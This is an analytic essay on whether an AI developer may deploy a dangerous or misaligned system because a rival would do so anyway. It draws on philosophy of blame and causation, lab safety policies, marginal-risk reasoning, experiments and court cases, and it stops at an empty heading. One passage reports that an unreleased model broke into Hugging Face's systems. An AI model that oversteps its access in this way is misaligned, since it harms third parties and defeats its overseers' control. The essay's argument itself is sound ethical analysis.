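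Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count causation and intention, as well as blameworthiness, as parts of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act been unable to affect that outcome. Jones intended Smith's death. Lab A presumably did not intend a catastrophe, since it would have been just as willing to deploy a harmless system. Lab A therefore fares even better than Jones on this account.

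### Blaming the labs together

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) were uneasy about how their measure of blameworthiness works in groups. They give the example of a hundred fishermen who share a lake, where all the fish will die if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Each thought his own choice would make almost no difference, so each has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, even though only the fishermen could have killed the fish. We can't object that their beliefs were careless, because what they predicted happened.

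Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group, asking how far its members could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating. They then reduce the blame according to how burdensome that coordination would have been. The fishermen might have lobbied for catch limits or put sensors on the boats. The test is whether they could have done these things, not whether they would have wanted to. If they had no common language and no way to communicate, they share little blame.

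Like Mu and Najib, they use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. They show that only this method satisfies three requirements: the shares add up to the group's blame, renaming people doesn't change their shares, and someone who adds more to every subgroup's blame never gets a smaller share.

Suppose talks between Labs A and B would have had a 60% chance of keeping both from deploying, and would have cost a quarter of N. The labs' joint blame is 0.6 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.45. If neither could have achieved anything alone, each gets half, or 0.225. Lab A can't reduce its share by saying that Lab B didn't want to talk. It would have to show that there was no workable way to reach an agreement, or that reaching one would have cost too much.

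Expecting others to act badly can even increase a person's blame. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven in which a good bill needs four votes and fails. One member who voted against it thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting for it, and that members could raise this chance by putting pressure on one another. Her degree of blameworthiness is about 0.073. If she had thought the chance was 40%, her blameworthiness would be about 0.125, because pressure would have improved the bill's prospects more. If the chance had been so low that pressure was hopeless, her blame would have fallen again. By the same reasoning, a lab that was sure its rivals would deploy unless somebody organised a pause had a stronger reason to try to organise one.

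The table applies all four accounts to Lab A in the standby case. In the first two columns, either lab's system would certainly cause a catastrophe if deployed. The third column is the example in which Lab A's deployment lowers the risk from 18% to 10%. For simplicity, the labs could have made a reliable agreement that neither would deploy, and neither holding back nor making the agreement requires any sacrifice. Lab A could not have arranged the agreement alone.

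| How to judge Lab A | Lab B certain to step in | Lab B 90% likely to step in | Lab B's system more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it have avoided being a cause? | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Beckers's two conditions | Responsible, to degree α | Responsible, to degree 0.1 + α | Not responsible |
| Difference it made alone | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Its share of the labs' joint blame | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

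The accounts differ most in the first column, which shows the case the "someone else" argument describes. Lab A avoids responsibility there only if we judge it by the difference it made alone. That difference measures how much Lab A could have achieved by holding back, but it is a poor measure of guilt, because it can be zero for both labs when each correctly expects the other to deploy.

In the last row, Lab B bears the rest of the blame in the first column. Mu and Najib's measure also gives half to a lab that released nothing, but this result is easier to accept from Friedenberg and Halpern, because they ask who could have prevented the outcome, not who caused it.

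### When everyone escapes

A responsibility gap occurs when something bad happens in a group and no individual is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, illustrate this with two factories on a river, each with 20 kilograms of pollutant. Fifteen kilograms is enough to kill the fish. They call a factory responsible only if it had a strategy that would have saved the fish whatever the other factory did.

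If the factories decide at the same time, neither has such a strategy, because the other might pollute. So if both dump their waste, neither is responsible. Even more strangely, if only one factory dumps its waste and kills the fish, it isn't responsible either, because the other might have killed them.

The gap shrinks if the factories act in turn and the second knows what the first did. If the first doesn't pollute and the second does, the second is responsible, since it could have been certain of saving the fish. But if the first pollutes, nobody is responsible, because the first could not have been sure of saving the fish and the second could no longer save them.

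Jiang and Naumov propose asking who is responsible for the gap. If the first factory had not polluted, either the fish would have lived or the second factory would have been responsible for killing them. Because the first factory could have prevented the gap, they say it has second-order responsibility. With three such factories acting in turn, the first has third-order responsibility if it pollutes. They prove that when any number of agents act once each, in a known order, someone is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of agents.

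In the standby case, Lab A acts first, so it has second-order responsibility for the catastrophe. It could have left the decision to Lab B, which would then have been unable to blame anyone else. This is a reply to a lab that calls its rival the reckless one, since Lab A acted before its rival could show whether it was. But it is a weak charge against a company whose system has killed people, because leaving a gap in responsibility is a much smaller wrong than causing a catastrophe, and knowing whom to blame would not have helped the victims.

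The remedy also requires a fixed order. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules are designed to create one, for example through give-way signs, so that we can say which driver was responsible for a crash. Labs in a race have no such rules. If each lab decides without knowing whether the other has launched, they are like the two factories that decide at the same time, and the responsibility gap remains.

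The gap arises because Jiang and Naumov hold an agent responsible only if it had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome. The lone polluter is responsible under Beckers's definition, because its waste killed the fish and it could have kept that waste out of the river.

### Responsible without being a cause

Braham and van Hees assume that people are responsible only for outcomes they caused. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio challenged this assumption in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004) with this example. Two workers at a chemical plant sit in separate rooms, each with a button. A leak will cause an explosion unless both press their buttons at the same moment. Each knows what to do, but both keep reading their magazines, and the plant explodes.

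Sartorio compares this with a case in which one worker neglects to press his button but the other button is jammed. She thinks his neglect did not cause the explosion in that case, because pressing the button would not have prevented it. It is hard to see why causation should depend on whether a jam or a lazy colleague kept the other button up, so she concludes that neither worker's failure was a cause in the original case either. But both workers are responsible in the original case. She explains that the explosion happened because the two buttons were not pressed together, and that each worker is responsible for that fact and, through it, for the explosion.

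Defenders of the NESS test would reject her first step, since they count both workers' failures as causes. But her argument is useful against someone who insists on the but-for test. Suppose we grant that neither lab's deployment was a cause in the simultaneous case. The catastrophe still happened because the labs did not both hold back, and each lab contributed to that by deploying. So even if Lab A showed that it did not cause the catastrophe, it could still be responsible for it.

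People can also be responsible, in more ordinary ways, for things they did not cause. Beckers mentions that a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship. A company might be responsible for its systems in the same way, whatever its rivals were planning.

### Did Lab A harm anyone?

Lab A might also argue that it harmed nobody. On the comparative account of harm, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If Lab B would have killed the same people on the same day, Lab A's deployment left none of them worse off. If Lab B would have killed them later, the only harm was the time they lost.

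On the comparative account, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Many philosophers think the preemption objection shows that this account is wrong. If a gunman shoots someone dead while a second gunman stands ready to fire if he misses, the first gunman has surely harmed the victim, even though the second would otherwise have killed them.

One response keeps the account but applies it to groups. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit held that people can together harm someone whom none of them harms individually. This approach works well for the simultaneous case, where both labs did something to the victims. In the standby case, it would count Lab B as part of a group that harmed people, though Lab B never deployed anything.

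Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern gave a different answer in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which defines harm by what an act caused rather than by what would have happened otherwise. Roughly, an act harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than both a default level of well-being and the alternative outcome used to show causation. In the standby case, the alternative is that neither lab deploys and the victims live. Lab A's deployment therefore caused them to die rather than live. Death is below any plausible default, so the deployment harmed them.

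The default is meant to handle a different problem. Suppose someone buys golf clubs for a friend, then decides to keep them. The friend is worse off than if he had received the clubs, but nobody has harmed him, because he had no reason to expect them. If the default is his life without the clubs, he is no worse off than the default.

The default has to be something like the life a person could have expected if nobody had deployed a dangerous system. Lab A could argue that people who live through an AI race can expect no better than a catastrophe, so their deaths would not fall below the default and Lab A would have harmed nobody. But by that reasoning, nobody could harm a person whom enough other people were already planning to kill.

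## Does being replaceable make it permissible to deploy?

Lab A's directors have to decide whether to deploy before there is any catastrophe to explain. They know what their own tests found, and they believe Lab B will probably deploy if they don't. Whether people would later hold them responsible is a separate question from which option is right.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would probably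 pursue the work with more zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, will tell George to take the job because his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but he objected even more to how obvious it looks to a utilitarian. On that view, taking part in weapons research counts for no more than failing to stop someone else from doing it. Williams thought that each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George loses his integrity if he has to give up his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that the efficient thing to do.

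George's replacement would do more harm than he would, whereas the replacement for Glover's scientist would do the same work. George's is therefore a worse-rival case, and he would make things better by taking the job. Anyone who agrees with Williams that George may still refuse will see little merit in the replaceability argument when a lab can't show that its deployment would improve anything.

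It is less clear that a company can use George's reasons for refusing. A company doesn't have the kind of personal integrity that Williams had in mind, though its employees do. Refusing is also harder to defend when many lives are at stake. In the earlier example where deploying lowers the risk of catastrophe from 18% to 10%, refusing would mean 640 million more expected deaths. Williams himself thought that Jim should probably shoot one villager to save the other nineteen.

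George is also much easier to replace than Lab A. Many chemists could do his job, and an engineer who refuses to work on a launch will probably be replaced within weeks, but only a handful of companies can build the most advanced systems. People who learned the excuse as employees may apply it to decisions about the whole company, where it is much less likely to be true.

### Acts that are wrong together

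Glover considered what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture. Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Under this principle, Lab A must not deploy, whatever Lab B is about to do.

If both labs follow such a rule, nobody deploys and nobody dies. If only Lab A follows it, the usual complaint is correct that the rule keeps Lab A from doing wrong but does nothing for the victims, who die anyway. But somebody will deploy if both labs reason that their own choice makes no difference.

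Derek Parfit tried to explain what is wrong with such acts without appealing to clean hands. He thought that people can harm someone together even if none of them does so individually, so an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, both labs act wrongly in the simultaneous case.

Like the group version of the but-for test, Parfit's claim covers only the smallest group of people who would have saved the victims by not acting as they did. In one of his examples, X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then does something that kills Parfit at once, because it is the only way to save a third person's life and Parfit is dying anyway. Parfit thought Y acted rightly. Y would have left him alone if X had not poisoned him, so X is the only member of the group and the claim does not cover Y.

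To be in Y's position, Lab A would have to show that it deployed only because Lab B was about to, and that deploying did some good that made up for its part in the deaths, as Y did by saving someone. A lab that had been planning its launch for a year before it heard of Lab B's would fail the first condition.

The standby case is awkward for Parfit because Lab B has deployed nothing. If Lab B's preparations count as an act, it did something wrong merely by getting ready. Some people will accept that conclusion about a company that was willing to release a deadly system. If the preparations don't count as an act, there is no set of acts, and we need another explanation of why Lab A's act was wrong, such as that it killed people.

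Many consequentialists would rather give up the idea that each lab acted wrongly. Frank Jackson argued in *Group Morality* (1987) that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the right thing, given what the others are doing. If a line of cars is going dangerously fast, and any driver who slows down alone will cause a pile-up, then the drivers ought to slow down together, but none of them ought to do so alone. A consequentialist can say the same of two labs that are each certain the other will deploy.

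This helps Lab A less than it seems to, because it excuses a lab only when holding back would have achieved nothing at all, and real labs are never certain of that. A consequentialist also has a reason not to accept the excuse in public, since companies will be more willing to deploy if they expect others to accept it.

Donald Regan found a deeper fault in the consequentialist position in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). To apply his point to the labs, suppose the outcome is good if both hold back and equally terrible if either or both deploy. If Lab B is going to deploy, Lab A does no worse by deploying too, and the same is true of Lab B. Both can therefore deploy and bring about the worst result, even though each did as well as it could given what the other did. Regan proposed that people should first find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan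 open to those who are, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. A lab that assumed, without asking, that its rival would deploy has skipped the first step.

### When the rival really is worse

The worse-rival version of the argument can succeed, but it needs evidence for three conditions: Lab B would certainly release a more dangerous system, Lab A's release would prevent this, and Lab A has nothing safer to offer. If all three hold, deploying saves lives, and only someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences will object.

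The condition that Lab A's release keeps Lab B out is easy to underrate. In the same example, deploying lowers the risk by 8 points if it keeps Lab B out, but raises it by 8.2 points if it doesn't affect Lab B's decision. So even with a rival twice as dangerous, Lab A has to be more than about 51% confident that its release will keep Lab B out for deploying to lower the expected risk. Software markets rarely have room for only one product, and a successful launch usually attracts competitors.

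A lab can avoid this difficulty by claiming to improve its rivals instead of replacing them, as Amodei does with his "Race to the Top". That argument supports having careful companies in the industry, but it doesn't show that they need to be in front. Amodei writes in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz picks up on this concession. If a company can set a good example from second place, it has less reason to accept the acceleration that comes with being first.

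Lab A also has trouble comparing the two systems' dangers, because it can test its own system but usually has to guess about Lab B's. When Lab A's tests show that its system is misaligned, it has strong evidence that its own risk is high but may have little more than a suspicion that Lab B's system is even worse. The worse-rival argument is therefore weakest in the situation that concerns us, where a developer knows or ought to know that its system is misaligned.

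Comparing deployment only with doing nothing makes deployment look better than it is, because Lab A could also deploy a more limited system, give Lab B its safety research, publish its test results or ask a regulator to step in.

Evidence about a rival also goes out of date. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI quoted by Axios, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of them, and he left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been the reason for building it. A lab that relies on the worse-rival argument should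 say in advance what news about its rivals would make it stop.

### When both labs use the excuse

Lab B can make the same argument about Lab A. We have treated Lab B's deployment as fixed, but its directors may be planning to deploy only because they expect Lab A to.

Lab A's excuse may be sound if its rival will deploy whatever Lab A does. But some rivals are reluctant. They would prefer that nobody deployed, and will deploy only because they expect Lab A to do so. If both labs are reluctant, each is right that the other will deploy, but neither would if it trusted the other to hold back. Neither lab can then claim to be in the position of Parfit's Y, because neither is in the position of X.

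If the race to deploy is a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by pressing on even if the others stop. A company that says it would gladly stop if everyone else did is instead describing a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each goes after a hare only if he doubts that the other will hunt the stag. Trustworthy information about what the others will do may be enough to solve a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to change the rewards. Executives who say both that they are in a prisoner's dilemma and that they would stop if others did should be asked which they mean.

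The more rivals a reluctant lab has, the more it needs to trust each of them to hold back. Suppose Lab A assigns a value of 10 to every lab holding back, 4 to deploying, and 0 to holding back while another lab deploys. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will too. If it has one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, Lab A should hold back. If it has nine such rivals, deciding independently, the chance that all nine hold back is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so Lab A should deploy. Ten labs can therefore end up racing even if each is fairly reliable and would prefer restraint.

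### What companies promise

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules both make allowance for competitors, though Anthropic's did not at first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone.

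Anthropic says that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world might be less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The worse-rival argument is a reasonable one against leaving AI development altogether. It gives much less support to releasing a particular dangerous system, since a company can withhold one system and continue its research. Nearly every developer can also make this argument, because nearly every developer considers itself more responsible than the worst one.

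In an appendix, Anthropic makes promises that depend on what its competitors do. The promises concern what it calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
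| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and careless, or nobody knows how careful it is | None, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

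The "someone else" argument is about the case in the last row, where a careless rival is ready to take Anthropic's place. Anthropic has promised to hold back when it is clearly not replaceable and when its rivals are all safe, but it has made no such promise for this case.

Because the first two promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, any doubt leaves Anthropic free to proceed, and there will usually be doubt. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own progress only afterwards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates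 AI systems and had extensive confidential data to work with, considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold, although Anthropic had judged otherwise. If it is this hard to tell what stage Anthropic's own models have reached, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about models that its competitors have not released.

Even with the threshold met, the first promise probably didn't apply that month, because OpenAI's best model was about as capable as Anthropic's. Anthropic held back anyway, going beyond what it had promised in writing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is much closer to what Lab A would have to do than the six-week training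 delay Amodei announced in the same essay.

OpenAI's rule starts from the opposite default. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits itself to certain safeguards before it deploys a system with dangerous capabilities, but reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It undertakes to do four things first:

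1. confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have really changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Under this rule, doubt about a rival counts against relaxing the safeguards. OpenAI also has to wait until the rival has released something, so it can't rely on a forecast that somebody would. Lab A could not have used the clause in the standby case.

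The fourth condition limits how far standards can fall, if "more protective" means more protective than the careless rival. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and every company is at 90 until one releases a system at 40. A company with OpenAI's clause could then go down to 41. A second company with the same clause could do the same, but the two could not push each other any lower. Only a new and more careless developer could lower the minimum again. So the clause can't start a race to the bottom, but it allows the least careful company to set the minimum for everyone else.

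The clause was also designed mainly for dangerous abilities. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but in 2025 it treated behaviour such as undermining safeguards only as a subject for further research. The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting it in August, after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds and gave the company's Astra model the highest rating for cybersecurity danger.

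### Risk compared with what?

OpenAI's third condition relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds over some baseline. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues helped popularize the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They complained that studies of whether open models help people make biological weapons often left out how much the same people could learn from a web search. Withholding a model doesn't reduce this risk if the model adds nothing to what a search engine already offers.

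This is sensible, but the result depends on the baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without AI models. A post-AI baseline includes the models that rivals have released, so it changes whenever someone releases another.

To see what a moving baseline permits, suppose ten developers release models one after another. Without AI, terrorists have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with an engineered disease. They will use whichever available model helps them most, and each new model raises that chance by half a percentage point. Every developer's rule allows it to release a model that adds no more than half a percentage point to the existing risk.

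| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added over rivals' models | Added over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Fifth | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Tenth | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

All ten developers have kept to the rule, and the risk is six times what it was. As with Glover's bandits, the small amounts add up. The same limit, measured from a pre-AI baseline, would have allowed only the first release.

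A fixed baseline can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an eleventh developer has a model exactly as dangerous as the tenth developer's. Compared with a world without AI, it adds five points, so the rule forbids its release. But terrorists already have the tenth model, so withholding the eleventh would deny everyone its benefits without making anyone safer. The moving baseline correctly measures what one developer can achieve by holding back, but it can't show whether the industry as a whole is taking too much risk. To judge that, someone has to set a limit on the total risk. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one case. To judge whether a model can stand in for the rare experts who could design new biological weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

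Rivals' releases are a good reason to discount the danger of misuse, but a very poor one to discount the danger of misalignment, unless the systems share a flaw that would make them fail together. Terrorists need only one model, so a second equally dangerous one adds little risk. But a misaligned system can cause a catastrophe by itself, no matter how many others are running. If ten such systems each have an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The tenth adds 0.91 percentage points to that, nearly as much as the first.

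Still more of the risk goes uncounted if the baseline includes systems that rivals haven't released but would. Suppose ten labs each have a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only one will deploy because the first to do so takes the market. If one lab holds back, each of the other nine has an independent 50% chance of being willing to deploy instead, so the chance that at least one does is 99.8%. The lab calculates that deploying adds 10% × 0.2%, or 0.02 percentage points, to the risk. Any of the ten could make the same calculation, and their answers would total 0.2 points. If all ten held back, the world would avoid the full 10 points of risk, so the labs' calculations together omit about 98% of it, even though each lab's arithmetic is correct.

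### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab that would hold back if its rivals did can promise to do so. If the rivals refuse, the promise requires nothing of the lab. Such promises also help to distinguish reluctant labs from determined ones, because a lab that declines a workable agreement can no longer say that it deploys only because its rivals do.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer would pause certain work, and the others would pause related work once notified. They would study the capability, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the loosest of the four versions, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. The stricter versions involve an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty.

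Conditional promises fail if everyone waits for someone else to begin. If all ten labs adopted the second promise in Anthropic's appendix, to match their competitors once every competitor is safe, but all ten started out careless, the condition would never be met and they would carry on as before. Even one careless lab would release the other nine from the promise. A promise that took effect when the three leading companies joined would be easier to trigger. It would hold only while the rest were too far behind to take over, which might be months but not years.

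Irving's temporary pause avoids this problem because it is unconditional at first. A lab might withhold a system for sixty days, then extend the pause if two named competitors did the same. It would risk sixty days of its lead to find out whether its rivals were determined to deploy or merely reluctant to pause.

Compliance is also hard to check, since each lab has to know what the others are doing with models they keep secret. Competition law is a further worry. According to an article in Lawfare, purely voluntary pauses raise little concern because they involve no agreement, and the legal risk depends on how much commitment a scheme requires. The schemes that give a lab the most assurance about its rivals may therefore carry the most legal risk.

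The leading companies have started to ask for arrangements of this kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day Anthropic announced its delay, proposes shared safety standards. Under the proposal, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, but it also says that it has paused training and evaluation of its own most capable models and that this has hurt it competitively. It has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be.

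Both companies have said that they want shared limits, and both have held something back before any were in place. Neither can now easily claim that its main rival would have deployed anyway, though each could still claim this about someone else, such as a Chinese developer.

### Does the excuse change what people do?

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they believe somebody else will do the harm anyway. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, 2020) reports the best-known experiments. Some participants decided alone whether to take money and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if any member took the money.

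A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups. The same effect appeared in a second experiment, where people chose between money for themselves and a charitable cause, and it grew when participants repeated the experiment. The researchers also asked people how likely their own choice was to matter, and these beliefs were one of the main reasons for the difference.

The group version closely resembles the case of the ten ready labs, because one willing member is enough to cause all the harm. A member who refuses saves the eight mice only if the other seven refuse too. If each of them has an even chance of refusing, the probability of that is 1/128, so refusing saves one-sixteenth of a mouse on average, whereas someone deciding alone saves one mouse by refusing. People who took the money in a group may therefore have been weighing consequences quite accurately and not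 just looking for an excuse. With the same even chances, half the mice survive on average when people decide alone, but only one in 256 survives when they decide in groups of eight.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people behave more selfishly when someone else could do the selfish act in their place than when it would not happen without them. The "replacement excuse", as they call it, made no difference where a social norm classed the act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could have done so instead.

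In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman found that moral restraint broke down completely when each trader could make several trades. Most earlier experiments had allowed each trader only one, so a trader who refused a harmful deal prevented it. With several trades allowed, others could take up the deals that a scrupulous trader refused. The researchers attributed the breakdown mainly to the belief that others would trade anyway. They also found that the norms themselves weakened, which may be why the protection that Bartling and Özdemir observed did not hold.

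These experiments show how often people act on the excuse, but not whether it is a good one. They also involved individuals making quick, anonymous choices for small sums. An AI company decides over months, under scrutiny from lawyers, its board and the press, and its rivals can see what it does and respond. That might make it more careful. But its directors answer to investors for lost revenue, each employee can say that a colleague or a competitor would have done it anyway, and its leaders have had years of practice with the argument. Companies that refuse to compete also tend to shrink or be bought, so the companies that remain are partly selected for having found a reason to keep competing.

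The finding about norms may be the most useful for AI, since companies and governments can influence what counts as unacceptable. Nearly everyone would agree that nobody should knowingly release a system likely to kill people. People agree much less on how much evidence of misalignment should stop a release, and developers' own safety rules now include clauses that treat a competitor's carelessness as a legitimate reason to do less. If Bartling and Özdemir's result applies to AI, those clauses could weaken the norm that would otherwise keep people from using the excuse that someone else would have deployed the system.

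## How do courts and statutes treat the claim that others would have done the same?

No court has ruled on whether an AI developer can defend a deployment by showing that a rival would have deployed a similar system. But company directors, insurers, coal miners and a member of a firing squad have made versions of the argument. Most courts give it little weight when the others did act, but decisions are fewer and less consistent when another party only would have acted.

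### When the others acted too

American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of case law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. In the third Restatement on torts (civil wrongs), a 2010 volume on physical harm sets out the but-for test in Section 26. Section 27 adds an exception: if each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time" had the others been absent, each counts as a cause. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), the Institute took this rule from the Minnesota case about merging fires. In the simultaneous case, this rule makes both labs causes.

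*Doull v. Foster* (2021), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, shows how rarely courts expect to need the exception. In spring 2011, Laura Doull saw a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, three times about shortness of breath, which Foster attributed to asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she died of the resulting disease in 2015, aged 43. A jury found that Foster was negligent in missing the clots but did not cause the death. An expert had testified that the disease was already so advanced that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference.

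Doull's family argued that because there were several possible causes, the jury should have asked only whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The court disagreed and kept the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. It dropped the substantial-factor test as confusing, except, for now, in claims about asbestos and other toxic substances. For rare cases like the two fires, it wrote a new instruction under which jurors need not apply the but-for test if each of two competing causes was "in operation" when the harm occurred and was sufficient alone to cause it. This exception would cover two labs whose systems attacked together, but not a lab on standby.

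Criminal courts have more reason to be strict, because a finding of causation can add years to a sentence. In the US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Marcus Burrage had sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died the next day with several drugs in his body. A federal statute sets a twenty-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The court held that "results from" means but-for causation, so Burrage could not receive the twenty-year minimum on that evidence. Justice Scalia gave the example of a baseball team that hits an early home run. If the team wins 1–0, the victory results from the home run, but if it wins 5–2, the victory does not, because the team would have won anyway.

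Burrage's heroin was not shown to be sufficient by itself, so the case differs from the simultaneous case. Scalia mentioned the standard example of two sufficient causes, in which one attacker fatally stabs a man while another independently shoots him in the head. Courts generally convict both of homicide, but Scalia neither accepted nor rejected that rule for the drug statute. If a prosecutor charged Lab A under a law with the words "results from", it would therefore be an open question whether the rule applied, even if Lab B had deployed too.

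The UK Supreme Court has gone furthest from the but-for test, though in an insurance dispute, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Businesses had policies covering losses from any case of a notifiable disease within a set distance, typically 25 miles. When the government closed businesses because of COVID-19, insurers argued that it would have done so even without the few cases near any one business. By that reasoning, no local outbreak caused the national measures, although the outbreaks together did.

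The court rejected the argument. It held that a measure was caused equally by every case of the disease that had occurred by the date of the measure, even though no single case was necessary or sufficient. One case inside the radius was therefore enough to link the loss to the policy. The court also overruled an earlier decision about a New Orleans hotel damaged by a hurricane. The hotel's insurer had refused to pay for business that the hotel would have lost anyway because the hurricane had wrecked the city. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt wrote the main judgment. Lord Hamblen had decided the hotel case as a judge, and Lord Leggatt had earlier been one of its arbitrators.

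The reasoning would suit a harm to which thousands of AI systems each contribute a little. But the judges were interpreting what insurers had promised to cover, and a victim suing a developer has no such promise to rely on. A court could accept the same idea of causation and still want another reason before making a very small contributor pay damages.

In the German leather-spray case, a company received reports from late 1980 that people had fallen ill after using its spray. According to Kirsch (2010), in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*, the company changed the recipe early in 1981 and briefly stopped production in April, and its managing directors held a special meeting on 12 May. They decided against a recall, and more people became ill. Each director could say that his own vote for a recall would have failed because the others would have outvoted him.

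In its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that directors who unanimously decide not to order a necessary recall are liable as joint perpetrators. Each director who fails to do his part in bringing about the recall is also a cause of its absence, even if the others would have blocked him. The court thought it obvious that the directors could not all escape liability by pointing to each other's opposition. German scholars still disagree about how to justify the result. Woerner (2017) finds it hard to fit board decisions, where nobody can detect one member's influence, into a criminal law built around individuals, and asks whether Germany needs a criminal law for companies.

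The judgment would be most useful against Lab A's own directors. They share a duty and vote on the same launch, so none of them could plead that the rest of the board would have approved it anyway. Lab A and Lab B make no joint decision, so a court would need evidence of a common plan before treating them as joint perpetrators.

### When another party would have acted

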